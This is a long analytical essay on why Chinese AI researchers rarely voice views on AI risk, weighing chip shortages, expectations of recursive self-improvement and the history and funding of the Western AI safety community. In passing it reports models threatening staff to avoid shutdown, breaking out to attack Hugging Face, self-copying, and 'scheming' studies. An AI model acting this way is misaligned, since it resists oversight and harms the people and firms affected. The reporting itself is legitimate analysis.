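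Pressure from employers can be expected to discourage American researchers from giving opinions on society too. Staff at American laboratories sign confidentiality agreements, and those who embarrass an employer may lose a job or a promotion. Jacob Coxon's warnings about AI, which alarmed many Americans in September 2026, came when he resigned from Anthropic. But an American who falls out with a company can still turn to journalists, courts, campaign groups or a rival firm, and the state is not usually on the company's side.

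Another test is to follow researchers who move from China to the United States. If they begin giving opinions on unemployment within weeks of arriving in California, they probably already held those opinions in Beijing. If it takes years, their new colleagues probably influenced them. The test is imperfect because those who leave may have been more outspoken to begin with, and many may stay cautious for the sake of relatives in China.

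## The view that beliefs about AI's progress and a shortage of chips set priorities

The Moonshot technicians who called safety research overrated cited their shortage of computing power, a reason unrelated to modesty or fear. Several analysts outside China explain such priorities by that shortage and by a belief about how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

### Why distance would make people calmer

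People worry mostly about what they think is near. Many American researchers fear recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a better one. If this loop speeds up enough, a point researchers call takeoff, people may lose control of it. The loop needs many chips, because testing an idea for a better model usually means training one. A laboratory that has few chips and trails the leaders will therefore expect takeoff later, and meanwhile it will have its staff work on catching up and on products that bring in money.

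Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, makes this argument most directly in *China is scared of AI* (2026). Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement too, he writes, but limited computing power and slower progress lead them to believe that takeoff is a long way off. Chinese officials seem to agree, so they concentrate on securing a supply of chips and spreading AI through the economy. They mostly fear deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that make people psychologically dependent, and unrest. Chan doesn't quote any researchers, and his evidence is mainly what officials and company founders choose to talk about.

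His argument also needs the premise that Chinese researchers think American laboratories are wrong about their own progress. A takeoff in California would matter in Beijing, so a Chinese researcher who believed those laboratories were close to one should be worried even if his own employer had no chips. Some people in Chinese technology circles do think the Americans are wrong, as the talk of "fear marketing" suggests.

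Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, offers a different reason for the calm. He was one of a dozen experts the journalist Derek Thompson consulted for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). In the United States, Sheehan said, AGI has always been "the anchor for how everybody sees AI", so people treat every safety incident and solved mathematics problem as a clue to whether AGI is close. China's leaders see AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, and they look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". The state's main policy, "AI+", promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, science and other fields.

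If Chan is right, Chinese attitudes should change as the chip gap closes, but if Sheehan is right, they could stay the same for years, because the difference lies in how people interpret each new result. Sheehan is describing political leaders, though, and researchers who follow the American debate on X every day may have adopted the American interpretation. Graylin and colleagues did find an attitude similar to the one Sheehan describes inside the laboratories, where people treated AGI as one long-term goal among several.

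Sheehan's picture of the leadership is also disputed. An analysis published by the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, rejects the idea that Beijing puts applications first. It cites as evidence the AGI pilot programmes that local governments began in 2020 and Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. But Xi was talking about AI in general, so his words fit both views.

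### Intelligence through robots

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese scientists increasingly expect machines to improve themselves, but many think the machines will need bodies to do it. That belief would supply Chan's missing premise. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes building a brain that understands language, images and the physical world, then giving it hands and feet. The model would learn from the results of its actions, completing the loop of self-improvement. Wu Yongming, who runs Alibaba, argues that existing data isn't enough to complete that loop, because it contains only what people have already expressed. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who has studied robots of this kind since the 1980s, expects AI to learn from people, then from virtual worlds, and finally from the physical one.

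Such a loop would be slow. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains why. A robot gets only a partial and noisy record of what happened when it acted, so engineers have to repeat each trial many times. Hardware breaks, and a mistake can injure someone. Software that rewrites itself on a server has none of these problems. People who think general intelligence has to be developed through robots will therefore expect years of warning, while some American executives expect months.

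The belief extends beyond a few founders to the developers of AI projects in Wuhan, who expect AGI to emerge from real-world inputs covering all human activity, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*. But Qian found no consensus. Z.ai still treats coding agents as central, and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks large models will remain the foundation for everything else.

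Qian also suspects that the belief grew partly out of the shortage. China's lack of chips is a severe handicap if writing software is the main route to AGI. If the route is robots, its factories become an advantage and its chips have time to improve. She thinks that these incentives and sincere conviction probably developed together, and that Americans, who have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, also lean towards a theory that suits them.

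One of her examples is relevant to Lambert's question about how models should behave. Zhu Song-Chun, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants AI to acquire its own values by living among people and learning from their example. He clearly has a view on the question, though it is very different from anything a visitor would hear at a company that trains chatbots.

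### Doubts about large language models

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), by Daniel Fu for the Jamestown Foundation, collects remarks from Zhu and other prominent sceptics. Zhu calls the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people exaggerate isolated successes into general promises. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the internet regulator, says large models are overhyped and still far from being real tools of production.

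Someone who thinks language models are overrated has little reason to worry about superintelligence. But some of the evidence for this scepticism is weak. Fu bases his claim that scepticism is the prevailing consensus on a Chinese Academy of Sciences survey from March 2023, published before China had released its own chatbot. He also quotes Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, who said in 2023 that building one foundation model after another wasted social resources. Li was objecting to duplication, and he expected developers to build many applications on the few remaining models.

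Fu's article itself contains counterexamples. Andrew Yao, who said nothing alarming about robots to Qian's readers, has warned of the "existential risks" of language models, citing a model that sent threatening internal emails to avoid being shut down. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears that AGI will surpass people in intelligence. Doubts about language models don't stop people from worrying about jobs, either. Cai Fang, a labour economist, says that the gains from technology do not trickle down into employment, citing the industrial robots that China has already installed.

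### How few chips China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. Chinese developers use more computing power than they own. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to data centres abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

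China's own chip production will not fill the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. UBS analysts estimated that China's leading internet companies had about $57 billion in capital spending in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can't beat America without better chips*.

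Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also restricted the renting of large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies have become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The rental rule affects some Chinese developers more than others. Paul Triolo told VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

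### How a shortage uses up people's time

A shortage of chips could crowd out other work, including safety research. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). He said American companies could spend a huge amount of it on next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. A researcher who wants to run a safety experiment at such a company has to compete with work on the next model for the remaining computing power.

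Scarce chips also make extra work for engineers. Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that adapting models to domestic chips takes a good deal of engineering time. Huawei's researchers have developed a way to train models with 4-bit numbers, which are much shorter than usual. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, tentatively suggests that American export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards such efficiency measures.

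Smaller companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit, according to the Hindustan Times, and must keep releasing models to raise the money they need. "Stalling out is an existential risk," says Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, meaning that a company that stalls could go bust.

This part of the argument plausibly explains only some of the silence. Safety research needs chips and staff, but researchers can have an opinion about unemployment without them. A shortage also doesn't explain why the researchers Lambert met took so little interest in business, since people whose employer must impress investors every six months have more reason than most to follow fundraising.

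The evidence from DeepSeek is mixed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that half of the company's core researchers were labelling training data, because it could not afford to buy as much as its American rivals do. But he also said that compulsory tasks should take up no more than half of anyone's working time, that staff could spend the rest on research of their own choosing, and that they rarely worked overtime, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If overload keeps researchers quiet, DeepSeek's should be among the more talkative. Chen Deli and Liu Shengyu, who both work there, fit that prediction, but they are only two people, and journalists notice what DeepSeek's staff say because the company is famous.

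### Chinese laboratories that are aiming for AGI

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, doubts that Chinese companies think so differently about the future. He described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" for believing that they take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people suppose. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, Moonshot names AGI alongside globalisation, and other companies have talked to shareholders about setting off recursive self-improvement.

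Statements to shareholders are poor evidence of what company leaders believe. Qian warns in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that "AGI" is often only a business buzzword in China, and Shanghai has an "AGI Bar" that makes fun of the hype. Liang's leaked remarks are more useful because he explains how the goal of building AGI changes what his company does.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke at a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026, and a purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Momentum Works, a consultancy, published a selection in English as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. The exact wording is therefore less certain than his broad aim of putting AGI before profits, which is well attested because TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes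 AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported it two months before the leak. DeepSeek took the affair seriously enough to suspend a second round of fundraising days after the comments went viral, as Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

According to the transcript, Liang said that each model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, so that the company can build the next one faster. He said AI was already very useful alongside people but could not yet do this work alone. The main obstacle was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training ends, and nobody had found a method that really worked. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive gradually, Liang agreed that there was "no critical point", but he thought progress might stop being linear once AI sped up AI research. He saw no ceiling to what larger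 language models could do.

These remarks contradict parts of the explanation. Liang runs one of the Chinese companies that American controls were meant to slow down, yet he has not given up on self-improvement or postponed it to the distant future. He also does not think it has to begin with robots, and expects self-improving AI to solve robotics afterwards. He considers world models, which simulate how the physical world responds to actions, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence.

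The minutes also weaken the link between believing in AI's progress and worrying about it. ChinaTalk's writers, who read them, report that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Investor meetings are an unlikely place to discuss those dangers, and these investors asked most about training on Chinese chips. Still, Liang apparently expects AI to speed up its own development and is not alarmed enough to bring up the risks. His gradualism may help explain this. If AI progress has no critical point, there is perhaps no single moment to fear, and a company can fix problems as they appear.

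Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has at least considered the fear of long-term risk and given an opinion on it. At the January summit he quoted an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi, according to which abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and fear must not halt progress.

Academic researchers in China now write openly about AI self-improvement. Several of their papers use a scale of levels that ends at "L5". Yi Duan and colleagues proposed one in 2026, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains its top level. At "structural L5", an AI system changes the mechanism by which it improves itself, and its successors inherit and reuse the change. "Effective L5" also requires researchers to have shown, with comparable budgets and independent assessment, that the successors are better. Duan and colleagues regard it as an open question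 whether such gains can accumulate reliably over generations.

Zhou and colleagues reserve L5 for robots whose improvement becomes more effective with each round, and conclude that nobody has built one. *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for machine learning engineering as a step towards recursive self-improvement. Bowen Zhou, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a co-author. TsinghuaC3I, a Tsinghua research centre, lists recursive self-improvement first among its subjects.

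Zhou and colleagues devote a section to safety, including the question of how people can oversee a system that keeps rewriting its own method of improvement. This supports the idea that researchers think about the risks of whatever they expect to happen. However, part of the section is about robots bumping into people, which a paper on robots would discuss whatever its authors believed about takeoff.

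Other Chinese groups do work that resembles "recursive self-improvement" without using the phrase. Qian's examples are the Shanghai Innovation Institute, whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and MiniMax, which said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. A Western visitor listening for the phrase would wrongly conclude that nobody was working on it.

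The Japanese company Sakana AI is a useful test of the argument from scarcity. It also works with far less computing power than the American leaders, which it presents as a helpful constraint in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet it has set up a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement. A shortage of chips evidently doesn't force people to think that self-improvement is far away. It can even be a reason to pursue it, since a company that can't buy more chips has to find better ideas.

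### Leaving alignment to the leaders

Chorzempa argues that ambitious companies might still neglect safety because they are followers. They see American laboratories dealing with the hard problems of security and alignment (making a model's goals match what people want) and "think they can piggyback on that work".

This would be a reasonable way to save scarce resources. The leader faces each new danger first, so a follower six months behind has that long to see what went wrong and copy the fix. It would also explain, as Chan's argument cannot, how someone can believe in AGI, want to build it and say little about its dangers.

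But the plan works only if the leaders solve the problems, publish the solutions and stay ahead, since a company that catches up would have nobody left to copy. It also fits open-weight models badly. OpenAI can watch for misuse on its own servers and cut off a user, but once DeepSeek has released a model's weights, it can't do either for the copies that other people run. Chorzempa describes the companies' thinking as an outsider, and he names no researcher or executive who has said this.

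Several people at the laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because a laboratory short of resources is more likely to cut corners. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and a company with more chips might use them to build a bigger model rather than to run safety tests.

### What happened as the gap narrowed and widened

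If expectations about AI's progress drive concern, attention to long-term risk should rise as Chinese laboratories approach the frontier. The past year offers a rough test. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said that the gap with the United States might be widening, and Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang was more optimistic by June. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, the software organisation Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the best models.

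Attention to loss of control rose over those months, but mostly outside the companies. Xi spoke of the risk in July, and a senior official of the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control". Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference in 2025 and 2026, saw a major change in Chinese thinking about safety between the two. Yet the laboratories that Graylin heard from in 2026 still gave the risk little priority. The people who knew best how close China had come had apparently changed their minds the least, whereas on this view they should have changed them the most. They may just be slower to talk about the risk, and a few months is a short time to judge by.

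The timing also suggests that Chinese concern was a response to what American models did, more than to the progress of Chinese ones. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was much better at cyberattacks, and in July OpenAI's models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan reports that Chinese state media covered the July attack widely and that the regulator's official cited such incidents. Some researchers were working on AI risks before China caught up. Early in 2025 a team at Fudan University showed that open-weight models could copy themselves, as Import AI (2025) reported.

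The gap between the best American and Chinese models has been growing again since November. Tom's Hardware puts it at up to nine months, and on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47. If Chan is right, company researchers should care even less about takeoff in 2027. If lack of time is the main problem, this change should be greatest at small companies such as Moonshot, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

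The chip shortage could instead increase concern about jobs. The founder of a Chinese education technology company told AFP, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, that the restrictions had barely affected firms that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. AI can therefore keep spreading through Chinese offices while the labs fall behind, and researchers who worry about near-term problems would have more reason to think about unemployment than about takeoff.

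## The view that American laboratories are the exception

On this view, scientists in most countries keep to their work or worry about harms they can already see. A researcher who worries more about jobs than about takeoff, or who leaves both to others, is unusual only by the standards of San Francisco. The professor who asked Nathan Labenz whether Americans really swap estimates of the risk of catastrophe over lunch was turning the visitors' question around. The question is then why the staff of a few American companies talk so much about the end of the world and expect governments to listen.

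The explanation is mostly historical. The American companies developed alongside a small group of writers, donors and students who were thinking about superintelligence long before useful chatbots existed.

### Where the worry came from

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines improved, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. A movement formed around that fear about forty years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and argued that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Many prominent safety researchers say his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, led them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

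The movement's other early centre was in England. In 2005 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom used part of a large donation from an IT entrepreneur to set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes clever eccentrics who had no teaching duties and felt little pressure to publish in journals. One of Bostrom's first hires, Anders Sandberg, had belonged to the same online community of people who hoped to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. Yudkowsky came to an early workshop. Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that creating a superintelligent AI would probably be humanity's last act, for good or ill. Elon Musk praised the book and gave the institute money, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risk.

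Musk and Altman then helped to found OpenAI in 2015. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now attacks it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had also absorbed these ideas before they started their company. In 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company that put safety first. Torres concludes that the profit motive explains at most half of why the leading laboratories exist, and that without these ideologies hardly anyone would be talking about AGI. This seems too strong, since Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to pursue more capable AI. But if Torres is right about the founders, the companies Lambert compares China with were started by people who already had a view of the long-term future and presumably hired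 others who shared it.

Effective altruism, a loose philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, supplied much of the money and many of the recruits. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an AFP article from October 2026, traces the movement's roots to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should make larger sacrifices for distant strangers. Some members later extended the argument to people not yet born, a position called longtermism, and came to treat preventing human extinction as a top priority. A philosopher AFP interviewed thought the movement's reliance on numbers made it appeal more to engineers than to humanities graduates.

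Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, gave Thompson a lighter explanation, which he called a hot take. He said the people building AI in the West are trying to build the utopias they read about when young, in novels by writers such as Iain M. Banks.

### Money, training and friends

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder until recently called Open Philanthropy, began funding work on AI risk in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. There were few researchers to fund, so it paid to train some. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project run by students linked to Stanford, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 scholars at a time, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These details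 come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Alexander Berger mentions that his wife works at MATS.

Coefficient's spending on technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety of all kinds in 2025, out of some $550 million from all the funders it lists. The numbers are partly guesses and include some grants twice, but Coefficient clearly dominates the field.

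The community has also survived the disgrace of a major patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader now in prison for fraud. He and his colleagues put more than $530 million into over 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and individuals, according to The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire has disrupted AI*. Most of this was apparently their stake in Anthropic, then a small start-up.

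Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher in Los Angeles whose earlier work was on China, noticed this money arriving and decided to study the people who received it. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which she co-wrote, argues that several overlapping groups have become one "epistemic community", whose members share both values and ways of deciding what is true. It examines how this happens through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a club that reads *Superintelligence*, take career advice from people who met in the same way, get a job working on language models, and read safety papers on a forum in the evenings. By then the student has opinions on extinction, friends who share them, and a choice of organisations that will help press those opinions on a government. A doctoral student at Tsinghua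 can get the same kind of job without any of this.

Podcasts are part of the same system. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, for instance, publishes long interviews with people who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who wants to switch to safety work can learn from these interviews what the specialists believe and whom to approach.

Ahmed and colleagues, who are critics of the community, studied how it reproduces itself rather than how many laboratory employees belong to it. Other figures suggest that active members are a minority even at Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the community. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence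 laboratory combined.

Political donations show a similar pattern. According to Transformer's analysis of official filings in *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to candidates by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. That is about 70 donors at a company that had 5,300 employees later in the year. OpenAI's staff gave about $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seemed to work on safety. The filings leave out small donors, and people may care deeply without giving money to a politician. Still, probably few Anthropic engineers have tried to influence an election.

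Share ownership, rather than the safety community, probably explains why Americans seemed to Lambert obsessed with fundraising. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares, and many stood to become millionaires after its stock market debut, as WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports. Staff with that much at stake will closely follow the price of computing power and the mood of investors, while a Chinese doctoral student on a one-year internship has much less reason to.

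### Twenty-five interviews

The best evidence that American companies differ from everybody else comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The researchers invited 182 people in the field to talk about AI systems that do AI research, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, which the paper defines as only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

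Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17, people feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would not keep up. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews people had doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of limits on computing power or data, or because AI might be poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

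The participants agreed much less about what to do. They split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Some thought any line precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger, and one expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". But almost all of them favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their own research.

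The most important split here is between companies and universities. Every participant at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that the company encouraged this. One had been impressed that leaders raised worries about it themselves. Academics often said they had thought little about it. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever considered the problem, and another participant said that anyone who raised it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

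If this is right, Lambert's contrast is partly between two kinds of workplace. On this subject, an American professor may have more in common with a researcher at Alibaba than with a former student who now works at Anthropic.

The study has very little evidence about other countries, as its authors admit. One participant, a professor at a Chinese university, said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies were "very application oriented" and just wanted to make some money with AI. A few participants with experience of Germany and Britain described similar scepticism. The Chinese professor was not indifferent himself, as he expected companies to remove people from AI research "by all means" and warned that researchers would become irrelevant.

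The study's main findings also call for some caution. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to accept. The authors found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, which also funded the research, so the sample partly reflects the safety community's own contacts. Many of the others had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops about it. Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and the authors used Anthropic's model Claude to classify people's positions for the charts. They do not claim to have measured a consensus. The contrast between companies and universities may be more reliable than the totals, because both groups were recruited in the same ways, but the groups had only seven and nine people.

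Only six interviews included a worry that people would lose their work or their relevance, and six mentioned concentrated power. The interviewers were asking about automated research rather than the labour market, so these numbers don't show that Americans ignore unemployment, but they do suggest that researchers can discuss the dangers of self-improving AI for an hour without mentioning wages.

The divide was also narrowing by then. David Krueger, one of the authors and a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the old attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

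### Researchers elsewhere

The exception extends to Britain. Besides Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Britain has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge since 2012. Jan Leike, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, worked at the Oxford institute before leading alignment research at OpenAI and later moving to Anthropic. But Oxford never quite accepted the institute's researchers. The philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute, according to a former manager, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The university froze the institute's hiring in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

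By then the British government had its own AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, which tests the strongest models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. It had about 100 staff in May 2026, some of whom had turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies for a salary of at most £145,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, calls alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government press release. In February 2026 the institute announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

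Britain has no large AI developer now that Google owns DeepMind, so its researchers can work on the risks in public jobs rather than at a company that creates them. But many of the institute's staff come from the American companies, and the head of its team that tests models by attacking them is a young American who studied at Harvard. The institute is therefore better evidence of how far the safety community has spread than of what the average British computer scientist thinks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute also depends on the companies' goodwill, since it has no legal power to make them hand over their models.

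The best-known French researchers have strong opinions of the opposite kind. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous" and that AI would not put large numbers of people out of work permanently. Arthur Mensch, who runs the Paris company Mistral, told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was really about creating God, and that he was an atheist. LeCun made most of his career in the United States, so working among Americans who worry about AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to share their fears.

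European officials have also listened to people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who campaigns on that risk, to help lead the drafting of its code of practice for AI developers.

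Much of the debate in India is about who gets left out. Nithya Sambasivan, then a researcher at Google in Bangalore, argued in 2021 that American methods for making algorithms fair do not transfer easily to India, where the data often miss women, rural people and the poor. AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, builds open datasets and models for Indian languages, which the large American companies have served badly. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has been building translation and other tools for African languages since 2019.

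In Africa, the debate about AI and labour concerns present conditions rather than forecasts. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Ahmed told Hendrix that such workers sometimes believe in the grand story of AI progress, although its benefits may never reach them. Some American funding is beginning to address these concerns. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That is much less than its $157 million for technical safety research.

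Some Japanese researchers ask how people and machines can live together. Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, known for robots that look like people, leads a state-funded project on a society in which everybody can act through robotic or digital avatars. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who has long worked on AI modelled on the brain, writes about "post-singularity symbiosis", or living alongside AI that is already more powerful than people. He takes superintelligence as seriously as researchers in Berkeley do, but concentrates on what happens after it arrives. Sakana AI has a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which is further evidence that Japanese work on AI goes beyond gentle robots.

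These examples are prominent individuals and projects, not a representative sample. An engineer building payment software in Bangalore may rarely think about the poor, and an engineer in Beijing may rarely think about extinction. Governments are less divided than the researchers, since Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all set up institutes similar to Britain's, according to The Star.

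Research on harms that already exist is also heavily American. The main conference on the subject is FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 416 papers FAccT published between 2018 and 2022 and found 128 that used data about people whose country could be identified. In 84% of these, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63% they were all American. Only 7% dealt exclusively with people outside the West. Many papers reused the same American data on incomes and criminal records. These figures describe the people studied, and the conference's attendance could look different, but the researchers who wrote the 128 papers worked in only 20 countries.

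This weakens the claim that Americans worry about extinction while everyone else deals with present-day problems, since Americans seem to lead the discussion of both. Perhaps the United States stands out mainly because so many of its universities, charities and companies pay people to comment on AI, and less because of any unusual fear. That would also explain why Lambert's observation covered economics and ethics as well as catastrophe.

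### Whether insiders see the danger first

The people who talk most about extreme risk may know the most about AI. Company researchers use models months before the public does. A former employee of a frontier company told Field and colleagues that people inside remember what AI was like two years earlier, and that the arguments people made then "just turned out to be false". Berger, who works outside the laboratories, had been sceptical of his colleagues' concern about AI and each year half expected progress to slow. He now says that people who expected AGI soon have made much better predictions than he has.

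Early access to strong models cannot explain the first warnings, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom raised the alarm before such models existed. Access may have persuaded later recruits, but some company researchers acknowledged in the interviews that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories, and such people would have been worried wherever they worked.

Working closely with the technology doesn't alarm people everywhere, either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects AI to speed up AI research, yet the dangers never came up at his meeting with investors. A defender of the insiders could reply that DeepSeek's models were still behind the American ones, and that Liang may be alarmed next year. That is fair, but it makes the claim that closeness produces alarm hard to test until a Chinese company takes the lead.

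Members of a close community can also convince one another of things without enough evidence. The magazine Transformer describes funders, researchers and company staff around San Francisco and London who work in the same few buildings, share houses and marry one another. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of this community. Some researchers have compared studies of "scheming" AI, which pursues hidden goals, with the experiments of fifty years ago that seemed to show apes learning human language. They argue that in both cases a small group that badly wanted a particular answer read too much into thin evidence. These critics take the risk seriously and want better experiments. Sceptical professors are also under pressure if raising the subject would lose them a grant or their colleagues' respect.

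### Whether the alarm serves the companies

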